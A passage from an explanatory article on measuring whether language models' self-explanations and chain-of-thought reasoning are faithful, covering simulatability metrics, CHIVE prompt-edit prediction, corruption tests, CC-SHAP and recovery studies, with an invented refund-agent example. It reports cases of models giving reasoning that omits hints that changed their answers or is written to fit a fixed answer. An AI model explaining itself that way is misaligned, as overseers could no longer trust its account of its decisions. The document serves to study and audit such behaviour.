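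|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The researchers conclude that randomness does not account for most of the missing improvement, and the corrected values support that conclusion. But the correction turns a near tie between the two models into a gap of about 7 points. The other 16 models have no such estimate, so a difference in NSG between two of them could come from how consistently they answer rather than how well they explain.

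Randomness also affects the count of misleading explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures imply a noise ceiling of about 94%, so around 6% of its answers differed from its usual one. In 7.4% of its cases, the explanation misled all five readers. Some of these may have been good explanations followed by an unusual answer.

If the reader's accuracy without an explanation is already close to the ceiling, a few lucky predictions can greatly change the result of the corrected formula, so the owner of the refund agent should also report the ordinary gain.

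### Readers that bypass the explanation

A reader can also score well by answering the question directly and ignoring the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested for this with classifiers that sorted texts into categories, such as the profession described in a short biography. Four language models served as readers and predicted the classifiers' labels. In the most basic condition, a reader received the task description, the category names and the text, but no explanation and none of the classifier's past decisions. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

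This score is surprising because the researchers had selected the test cases so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. Let r be the share of the first half on which the reader gives the classifier's label, and e the share of the second half. Then

score = ½r + ½e.

A reader that always gives the correct label matches the classifier on all of the first half and none of the second, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires r and e to add up to 1.4. Since r cannot exceed 1, e must be at least 0.4. The reader that scored 0.7 therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its decisions.

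This can happen if the reader solves the task in a similar way to the classifier, but not if it solves the task correctly. A text that misleads one model may well mislead another. Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, in which case the classifier's "mistake" is the sensible answer. Similarly, a reader might predict many of the refund agent's departures from shop policy because it would make the same ones.

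Poché and colleagues propose that the readers' predictions depend mainly on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change them only slightly. In one test, the readers had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained the dentist category with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both led to an average score of 0.712. Telling the reader explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset with categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where readers did worse without explanations. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove that the readers ignored the explanations. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four readers and lowered those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

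ConSim, an earlier version of this test, tried to block the shortcut by replacing category names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", so that a reader would need the examples and explanations to work out what each label meant. Poché and colleagues show that this creates another kind of label leakage. They invented an explanation that only links "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it outscored every real explanation method. Hiding category names inside explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym could also reveal the category.

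They recommend several remedies, most of which the shop owner could adopt:

- Include more cases where the target model is wrong. If half the sample consists of departures from shop policy, a reader that relies only on the policy will be right just 50% of the time.
- Add an explanation that does nothing but leak the label, and distrust any method that cannot beat it.
- Use several readers, prefer capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
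- Choose tasks that a reader cannot easily solve from general knowledge.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.

With the first remedy, the sample contains extra departures and no longer shows how often a reader will be right in an ordinary week, so the owner also needs an ordinary sample. The evidence comes from readers with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, and stronger readers might make more use of explanations.

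Simulatability gain and NSG subtract how well a reader predicts without the explanation. A reader that ignores explanations therefore does not raise either score, but it can make a good explanation look useless.

### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Karvonen and colleagues used a harder prediction task. Their system, CHIVE, is the investigator that traced Gemma's coding mistake to the names of a function's inputs. It produces test cases as follows:

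1. Sample. The target model responds to each prompt 30 times.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. Edit. The investigator changes the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
4. Label. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. The researchers drop edits in between.

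Renaming the inputs in the Gemma example changed the frequency by 83 points. With 30 responses to each version, the difference has a standard error of up to 13 points, so the gap between the two thresholds prevents many labeling errors. The gap also excludes edits with moderate effects, which might be harder to predict.

A reader sees the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 points. The model that writes the description has no access to the result, so the description cannot reveal it. Many ineffective edits are also convincing, because the investigator thought they were worth testing.

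The researchers first used this task to test three tools that read a target model's activations, its internal numbers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into labeled features. The table gives results for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B. The score is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen effective edit as more likely to work than an ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

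| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two clearly hurt Gemini's performance. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

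In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the reader had leaned toward the right answer.

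The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior shows up as a concept with no connection to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already. This is further evidence that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones.

Nobody knows the highest score a reader could reach on this task, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edit. But it seems possible to score somewhat higher than Opus. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on thousands of results from edits to their own prompts. On the full set of test edits, before quality filters, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

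The researchers also trained both Qwen models to explain their own behavior, using the investigator's reports as examples. Five readers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of edits with and without these explanations. The explanations did not help before training, but afterward they improved the weakest readers' predictions and worsened those of the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong, which led strong readers to give up some correct predictions they could already make from the conversation.

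### Why the two studies disagree

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested what models write about themselves, not what tools read from their activations, so the result for the three tools does not contradict it. The paper does disagree with Karvonen and colleagues about self-explanations, which helped readers predict all 18 of its target models but neither of the two that they tested before training.

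The readers' strength cannot be the whole reason. The strongest readers gained least in the first study, but in the second, untrained explanations did not help the weaker readers either.

Differences between the tasks are a more likely cause. A patient record has about ten features, so an explanation that mentions most of them will usually cover a change to one or two. A long conversation can change in many more ways, and an explanation may not mention the phrase that someone later edits. CHIVE also selects behavior that seemed odd to the investigator, and the reasons a model would normally give are least likely to be right for such behavior.

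The two studies also use different baselines. In the first, a reader without an explanation saw only which of two answers the target model had chosen. In the second, the reader always saw the full response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may be a reason, and results within the first study support this. With the same formula and readers, average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For the moral dilemmas, the explanations of all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. Neither team tested its readers on the other's cases, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. Self-explanations will probably help the refund owner most when requests vary in a few known ways, as they would on a fixed form.

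The studies also reach different conclusions about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 results of editing one model's prompts, then did the same with results from the other model. In both cases, the model being predicted did no better at predicting its own behavior than the other model did. This suggests that another model may catch up if it has enough examples, though it doesn't rule out the small advantage in the first study, where models explained themselves without special training.

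### People as readers

Most of this evidence comes from language models acting as readers, and people may respond to explanations differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. One alteration changed "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car.

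The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though part of this rise may have come from participants seeing the question a second time. The participants' notes also show that they relied on details that sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

All the accuracy-based simulatability metrics above would count this as a small improvement, but the log score might not. If the ratings correspond to probabilities of 0.65 before the explanation and 0.90 after it, the average log loss would rise from 0.67 to 0.91 nats. An owner who wants to know whether explanations help staff should therefore ask for probabilities and score them.

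Explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. Across question and explanation types, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models could decline to predict, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on similar questions about as well as people agreed with each other, so an owner would need to check whether a model can stand in for staff.

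Accuracy also depends on how researchers alter the questions. Without explanations, people were right on 36% of questions that reversed an assumption and 82% of questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some". Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 points, depending on the type of alteration. With 100 predictions per type, those differences are too small to show which type is best for measuring an explanation's value.

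### Different kinds of explanation on one scale

Researchers can also use simulatability to compare very different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three target models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations came from the target model, and others from a program that altered parts of the passage to find which ones most influenced the answer. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

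| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence plus key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's reason after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

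Quoting the influential sentence helped much more than fluently rewording the evidence, so fluency does not explain the gains. The advantage of reasoning over a reason given afterwards may be specific to this task, since Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, and neither did Hong and Roth with the yes-or-no questions.

To find out how much of the gain was specific to each model, Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the reader's accuracy on the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. That is about 90% of the benefit, close to the share that other models' explanations provided in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. One model's reasoning can help predict another's answers by pointing out facts about the passage, such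 as that it never mentions the office named in the question. Each model's own reasoning still helped most, so some of the information was specific to that model.

The researchers also checked the results without a prompted reader, by training small models to imitate each target model, with or without explanations as extra training material. Only the reasoning written before an answer consistently improved the imitation, so the benefit of quoted sentences may depend on how a reader uses them in a prompt.

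### The metrics against five tests

The table compares the metrics with the tests for rule sets. "Partly" means that a study ran something close to the test. Swapping explanations between models is a partial mimicry check, because it measures how well an account of one model predicts another. A full recovery study would plant a known rule and check that the metric scores a true explanation above a false one. The models in *Pando*, with their true and false reasons, would suit such a study. None of the studies here ran one, although researchers have scored simulatability on edited models, as the next section describes.

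| Metric | Held-out cases | No-theory baseline | Rival explanations | Mimicry check | Recovery study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | Only if the reader predicts new cases | Yes | Yes, in Hong and Roth's comparison of six kinds | Partly: reasoning swapped among three models | No |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | No: the reader predicts the explained answer | Yes | Not required | No | No |
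| Precision and generality | Yes | No | Partly: two kinds from each of two models | No | Partly: models defended answers they had rejected |
| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Yes | Yes | Yes: other models explained the same answer | Partly: explanations swapped between model families | No |
| Prediction of prompt edits (CHIVE) | Yes | Yes, with the full conversation | Yes: three tools | No | No |

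## How faithfulness metrics measure up

Simulatability metrics score an explanation by how much it helps a reader, but most faithfulness metrics involve no reader. Instead, a researcher changes the target model's input or its written reasoning and checks whether the explanation fits the effect on the answer. Many of these metrics score a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before answering.

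### Three families of metric

Counterfactual edits test whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer. The researcher inserts a word into the input, and if the answer changes, the explanation fails unless it mentions that word. Suppose the refund agent grants a refund for "a kettle" but denies one for "an old kettle", explaining only that the customer sent no photo. The explanation fails because it doesn't mention that the kettle was old.

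A related test adds a hint, such as "I think the answer is B", and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The result depends on the method used to judge acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compares three such methods and argues that a single percentage cannot describe a model's faithfulness. Failure to mention the hint is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, find that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. In some models, other metrics rated as faithful more than half of the chains that failed the hint test.

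Corruption tests damage an agent's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. For example, a test could damage the reasoning "The kettle arrived cracked. Cracked goods qualify for a refund." Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short, so the agent must decide after "The kettle arrived cracked."
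- Adding mistakes changes a step, for example to "The kettle arrived intact", and lets the agent continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords it, for example to "The customer received a kettle with a crack."

If the agent relies on its reasoning, the first three should change the decision and the paraphrase should not. In the original study, reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Newer versions replace the yes-or-no verdict with the drop in the probability of the original answer, ẑ − ẑ′. Here ẑ is the probability before the damage and ẑ′ is the probability after it. If the probability of a grant falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the score is 0.35.

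CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, which average a word's effect on the output over different combinations of the other words. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they match. Suppose "cracked" contributes 0.1 to the agent's decision and "photo" contributes 0.9, but "cracked" contributes 0.9 to the explanation and "photo" contributes 0.1. The score is then 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22.

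All of these metrics score one explanation at a time, usually on one input, without requiring a rival explanation or a prediction about a new case. They also have no natural baseline, so a drop of 0.35 might be large for a request the agent could decide without reasoning and small for a difficult one. Corruption tests and CC-SHAP also require the target model to process the explanation's text. The owner could insert rule set A into the agent's reasoning, but the score would then show how the agent responds to that text, not whether A describes the decisions the agent makes when the text is absent. Counterfactual edits are easier to adapt, because the owner can check whether a rule set mentions the features that change the agent's decisions.

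### A recovery study for metrics

To test a faithfulness metric, a researcher needs explanations that are known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by planting different facts in two copies of a language model, so that both copies give the same answer for different reasons. Each copy's reason is usually faithful to that copy and unfaithful to the other. An exception is the second copy's reason in the analogy task, which is faithful to both copies because Paris is a city in France for both. The table gives an example from each of the study's four tasks.

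| Task | Question | First copy's reason | Second copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No, she is a researcher | No, she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | France, because both cities are capitals | France, because each is a city in its country |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Two: apple and grape | Two: dog and grape |
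| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | No, he has 4 and Eastwood has 7 | No, he has 3 and Eastwood has 7 |

The researchers planted most facts by stating them in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one would mention the planted fact. They then applied a metric to one copy and checked whether that copy's own reason got the higher score. They call the result causal diagnosticity:

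D = (1/n) Σ dᵢ,

where n is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is 1 if the copy's own reason scores higher, ½ if the two reasons tie, and 0 if the other copy's reason scores higher. A metric that gives random scores has an expected D of 0.5.

### How ties changed the result

The first version of the paper counted a tie as 0. It reported that no metric beat 0.5 across all tasks and models, and yes-or-no metrics seemed to score especially low. Simulatability, which the researchers measured by whether a small language model could predict the answer, scored 0.013 on fact checking with the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Counterfactual edits scored 0.000 on every task.

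Those scores are hard to interpret because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result. Suppose a metric ties on 98 of 100 pairs, scores the right explanation higher in one pair, and scores the wrong one higher in the other. The old formula counts ties as failures and gives the metric 1/100, or 0.01, as if it were almost always wrong. Counting each tie as ½ gives (1 + 49)/100, or 0.50, which correctly indicates that the metric does not distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. The 0.5 baseline was also wrong for these metrics. A metric whose output was yes or no at random, with equal probability, would tie on half the pairs and score the right explanation higher in a quarter of them, so the old formula would give it 0.25.

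In the published version, simulatability scores 0.501 on the same task and model. If only the formula changed, the two figures imply that about 98% of the pairs tied. The design makes such ties likely. "No, she is a researcher" and "No, she is a lawyer" both reveal the answer, so a reader predicts "no" from either. The reasons would lead to different predictions on another question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer, but the test includes no such questions. The result is therefore evidence against scoring an explanation on the answer it explains. It is only weak evidence about counterfactual simulatability, which uses new questions.

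Zaman and Srivastava also changed how they score the corruption tests. The first version used the size of the change in probability, whatever its direction, but the published version counts only a drop as a sign of faithfulness. Suppose a copy gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with its own reason, 0.6 with the other copy's reason, and 0.8 when dots replace either one. Replacing its own reason lowers the probability by 0.1, and replacing the other copy's reason raises it by 0.2. The old method wrongly scores the other copy's reason higher (0.2 against 0.1), while the new method correctly scores the copy's own reason higher (0.1 against −0.2).

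The table shows the published scores, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. The CC-SHAP scores are for reasoning written before the answer.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
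| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler tokens now score significantly above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, so the claim that no metric beats 0.5 throughout no longer holds. With Gemma on fact checking, their score rose from 0.28 in the first version to 0.89. In that version, Zaman and Srivastava found paraphrasing the most reliable metric, with scores above 0.5 in all eight combinations, though significantly so in only five. The ranking depends too much on how researchers treat ties and signs to be a good basis for choosing a metric yet.

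The advantage of graded scores over yes-or-no scores also shrank. On fact checking with Qwen, the graded version of filler tokens' lead over the yes-or-no version fell from 0.82 to 0.33. For paraphrasing, the yes-or-no version did slightly better on three of the four tasks.

Filler tokens may also succeed for a simpler reason than measuring faithfulness. One variant replaced the whole explanation with the same short string of symbols. This makes ẑ′ identical for both explanations, so the metric gives a higher score to whichever one made the model more confident in its answer. This variant did better than the original on three tasks and about as well on the fourth. Confidence is a reasonable guide when the planted fact is in the prompt and only one of the explanations agrees with it, but in ordinary use a persuasive false explanation could also raise confidence.

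The study also assumes that planting the facts worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how likely each explanation was under each copy of the model, since a copy's own explanation should be more likely than the other copy's. This was true for nearly all pairs on fact checking but fewer than half on the analogy task, probably because the planted facts contradicted well-known capitals. The researchers call the analogy results unreliable. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt worked better for analogies and object counting but much worse for fact checking.

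With the analogy task excluded, the adding-mistakes, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP metrics all score between 0.38 and 0.62, so they are weak evidence about any single explanation, at least for short explanations and models of this size. The filler-tokens metric does better, but in multi-step reasoning with Gemma it still rates the wrong reason higher in about four pairs out of ten.

The published version leaves out the counterfactual edits test. That test requires the model to write a new explanation for each altered input, so it cannot score an explanation that the researchers supply. The test's earlier score of zero is not evidence that the test fails.

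### Repairing counterfactual edits

Counterfactual edits have a similar problem with cases that carry no information. The usual score is

1 − (1/N) Σ Δᵢ(1 − mᵢ),

where N is the number of edits, Δᵢ is 1 if edit i changed the answer, and mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit. An edit that leaves the answer alone can never count as a failure. If 4 of 100 edits change the refund agent's decision and its explanations mention none of the four, the score is still 0.96.

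*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a correction first developed for text. It measures how much each edit shifts the probabilities of all possible answers, then correlates that shift with whether the explanation mentions the edit. If removing a photo lowers the probability of a grant from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift of 0.3 counts even though the decision stays the same. An explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass the yes-or-no test, but it earns no credit under the correlation because it mentions large and small influences alike.

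The researchers removed single objects from thousands of pictures and questioned eight models that read both images and text. The yes-or-no scores were often close to their maximum and barely distinguished between types of explanation. The correlation was higher for explanations written after the answer than for reasoning written before it. Hong and Roth had found the opposite order when they measured how much each type helped a reader predict answers about Wikipedia passages. The two studies used different tasks and also measured different properties, since an explanation can mention the objects that influenced an answer without helping anyone predict the next one.

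The researchers also had 141 of the program's judgments about whether an explanation mentioned the edit checked by people, who found 130 correct. Editing a picture can leave traces that affect the answer, so the researchers ran pictures through the same editor without removing anything. This changed the answers less than removing an object did. The owner of the refund agent could run a similar check by resubmitting each request with a harmless change, such as a different order number.

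### Metrics that point the wrong way

Human judgment offers another check. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, published a collection of reasoning chains that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used it to test a common corruption metric that deletes one step at a time:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i)|,

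where T is the number of steps and a is the model's answer. A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. The researchers calculated how often the metric rated a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the metric got 0.349 on 633 chains from two models, so it was wrong more often than right.

Angdembay and colleagues propose that a model that can solve a problem scores low because it can work out the answer again after losing a step. A model that wrote its reasoning to fit a fixed answer may have no other way to reach that answer, so deleting a step has a large effect. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the reasoning is honest.

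They found the same reversal without human labels. They collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, then switched to the right answer after a hint without mentioning the hint. The metric scored 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. This supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that the evidence is not fully independent, because the faithful chains came from problems the model had solved without help.

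A language model that judged the reasoning by reading it scored much higher, at 0.771 on the same chains. But flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful would have scored about 0.70, because 69% of the unfaithful chains in the collection led to wrong answers. On the full set of 1,303 chains, the judge scored 0.830 where the answer was right and 0.679 where it was wrong, so an owner who investigates the agent's mistakes would be using the judge where it is less reliable. The labels are also limited, because the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and they could see only the text, not the computation that produced it.

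These results need not conflict with the success of filler tokens in the study with planted facts. That study compared different explanations for the same question, so the difficulty of the problem stayed constant. In the human-labeled collection, the metric compared chains about different problems, so its score also reflected how much help the model needed with each. For any metric, comparing two explanations of the same answer is therefore safer than comparing scores across answers.

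A changed answer is also not clear evidence that a model had been following its reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) found that, in medical multiple-choice questions, most edits that damage the reasoning in clinically meaningful ways leave the correct answer defensible, so a good model might keep its answer after such an edit.

Training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric does not reliably improve its scores on the others, as it should if they all measured one property. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do better on one metric at a time. Training on one of the four corruption tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. The overlap is modest, since about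 half would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other tests. A claim that a model has become "more faithful" should therefore name the metric.

### Whether prediction is enough

Researchers who score faithfulness by prediction, as NSG does, hold that a faithful explanation must help someone predict related behavior. If the agent says it denied a refund because the photo was missing, that implies something about how it would handle the same request with a photo. The requirement is reasonable because an explanation that implies nothing about any other case cannot turn out to be wrong. Some researchers now train models on this principle. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a method by Hase and Potts that rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

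The objection is that a theory can predict well through a correlated feature and still misstate the cause, as rule set A does when the agent looks only at photos and nearly every customer with a defect attaches one. This objection is decisive against testing predictions on ordinary cases, but much weaker against testing them on edited ones. If the owner removes the photo from a complaint about a cracked kettle, A predicts a grant and B predicts a denial. Similarly, the two copies in the Rihanna example agree on whether she is a singer but should disagree on whether she is a lawyer. Prediction can settle a dispute between theories that name different input features if the test separates those features.

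The edit must not give the agent another reason to change its decision. If the customer's message says "see the attached photo" and the owner deletes only the file, the agent may deny the refund because the request now looks suspicious. The owner should delete that sentence too, and also try the reverse edit, adding a photo to a request that had none.

Other disputes concern what happens between the input and the answer. Suppose the owner establishes that the agent grants refunds when a request includes a photo. One theory is that the agent responds to the photo directly. Another is that the photo raises an internal estimate that the item is defective, and the agent grants refunds when that estimate is high. If the estimate is high exactly when there is a photo, both theories predict the same decision for every request, so no edit to the input can distinguish them.

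To separate them, a researcher has to change the internal state while keeping the request the same. One technique is activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into another. The researcher would run a request with a photo, replace the numbers that represent the defect estimate with the corresponding numbers from a request without a photo, and check whether the grant becomes a denial. If it does, the photo affects the decision through the estimate. This assumes that the researcher has found the right numbers and that the patch changes nothing else.

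Whether the agent's written reasoning contributed to its decision also depends partly on the model's internals. A researcher can change "no photo attached" to "photo attached" in the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. But the altered sentence is new input, and it may change the decision even if the denial was already determined before the model wrote the original sentence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared such text edits with activation patching, a stricter internal test, on simple lookup problems. Under activation patching, roughly three quarters of the reasoning steps affected the answer. Text edits gave a higher figure in every condition, and the gap was widest on the easiest problems. The paper recommends treating scores from text edits as upper bounds, although it tested only two small models from one family.

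Several newer metrics use evidence from inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to compare what causes the answer with what causes the explanation, an aim close to that of CC-SHAP. Comparisons of this kind leave a gap, because the same concepts can be active during the answer and the reasoning without affecting the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore removes the shared concepts inside the model and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. That method can test only what the reasoning states, so it would miss a photo that influenced the decision but that the reasoning never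 mentioned.

Internal metrics need recovery studies as much as other metrics. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several on two models that an outside criterion had already ranked. All of them distinguished the two models, but one that works by blocking a model's attention to parts of the text ranked them in the wrong order.

They also require access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its agent from a supplier will not have. Whether that matters depends on what the owner plans to do. An owner who wants to forecast refunds after making photos optional only needs to know that photos change the decision, and a few dozen edited requests can show that. An engineer who wants to retrain the agent to stop relying on photos has more reason to examine its internals, because the retraining could remove the direct response to photos but leave the defect estimate unchanged.

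## A complete comparison, worked through

Suppose the shop's owner runs the whole procedure to decide which rule set to rely on. Under rule set A, the agent grants a refund when the customer reports a defect. Under B, it does so when the customer attaches a photo, and under C, when a refund would be fair. All the figures for the shop are invented.

### Setting up the test

The owner takes 600 requests from the log: 300 for writing the rules, 100 for choosing between wordings and 200 for the final test. The owner also builds 60 discriminating cases, 30 that describe a defect but have no photo and 30 that have a photo but no defect. The agent answers every request ten times, except the 300 used for writing the rules.

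Two language models from different developers serve as readers. For each request, each reader applies each rule set ten times, and its most common answer is its prediction. A real test should add at least two human readers, but this example uses only two readers to keep the table small.

Before opening the final set, the owner writes down the rival rule sets, the readers, the score and the smallest difference that would matter. Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, recommend this for cognitive models and compare it to fixing the players and the rules of a game. Otherwise, a researcher might add a weak rival to make the others look good, or pick whichever score favors their theory. Lee and colleagues illustrate the second risk with two fictional models of the same data, where correlation and likelihood favor one model and squared error, AIC and BIC favor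 the other. The shop's owner decides to rank by log score and also report accuracy, which is easier to read.

The owner also tests the procedure on known rules by telling one copy of the agent to follow A and another to follow B. The procedure picks the right rule set both times.

### Reading the results

The table shows the percentage of the agent's responses that each reader predicted correctly. The owner scores only A and B on the discriminating cases because those cases are meant to distinguish between the two.

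| | Logged requests, reader 1 | Logged requests, reader 2 | Discriminating cases, both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule set | 70 | 65 | |
| Rule set C | 74 | 66 | |
| Rule set B | 78 | 78 | 20 |
| Rule set A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Noise ceiling | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The bottom row helps interpret the others. In this example, the agent gives its usual decision 80% of the time on every request. A theory loses 0.3 points for each logged request on which it predicts the opposite decision, because it gets 20% of the responses right instead of 80% on one request in 200.

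Without a rule set, the readers score 70% and 65%, so they get the agent's usual decision wrong on 33 and 50 requests. A doesn't deserve credit for its full 80%, because the readers can predict most of the agent's decisions from general knowledge. A rule set can add at most 10 points for the first reader and 15 for the second.

With C, the first reader is wrong about 20 requests and the second about 47. They must disagree on at least 27 requests, so C can't be treated as a single theory with a single score. If C corrected 18 of the first reader's predictions and made 5 correct ones wrong, the first reader gained 3.9 points, with a paired standard error of 1.4. The second reader gained less than a point, which is not distinguishable from zero. The first reader's gain could also be due to chance if its standard error is underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift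 in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which here would make the real standard error at least 2.4 points.

With 78% accuracy, B can't be dismissed as a forecasting tool. It is wrong about only six logged requests, and A's whole lead in the log comes from those six, the only ones on which A and B disagree. The six customers could easily have something else in common, such as the same product, so the log alone is weak evidence that the agent responds to defects.

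On the 200 logged requests, A reaches the noise ceiling with both readers, so no other theory could be more accurate on those requests, though one could tie with A. The result also rules out a serious problem with A's wording, at least for these readers.

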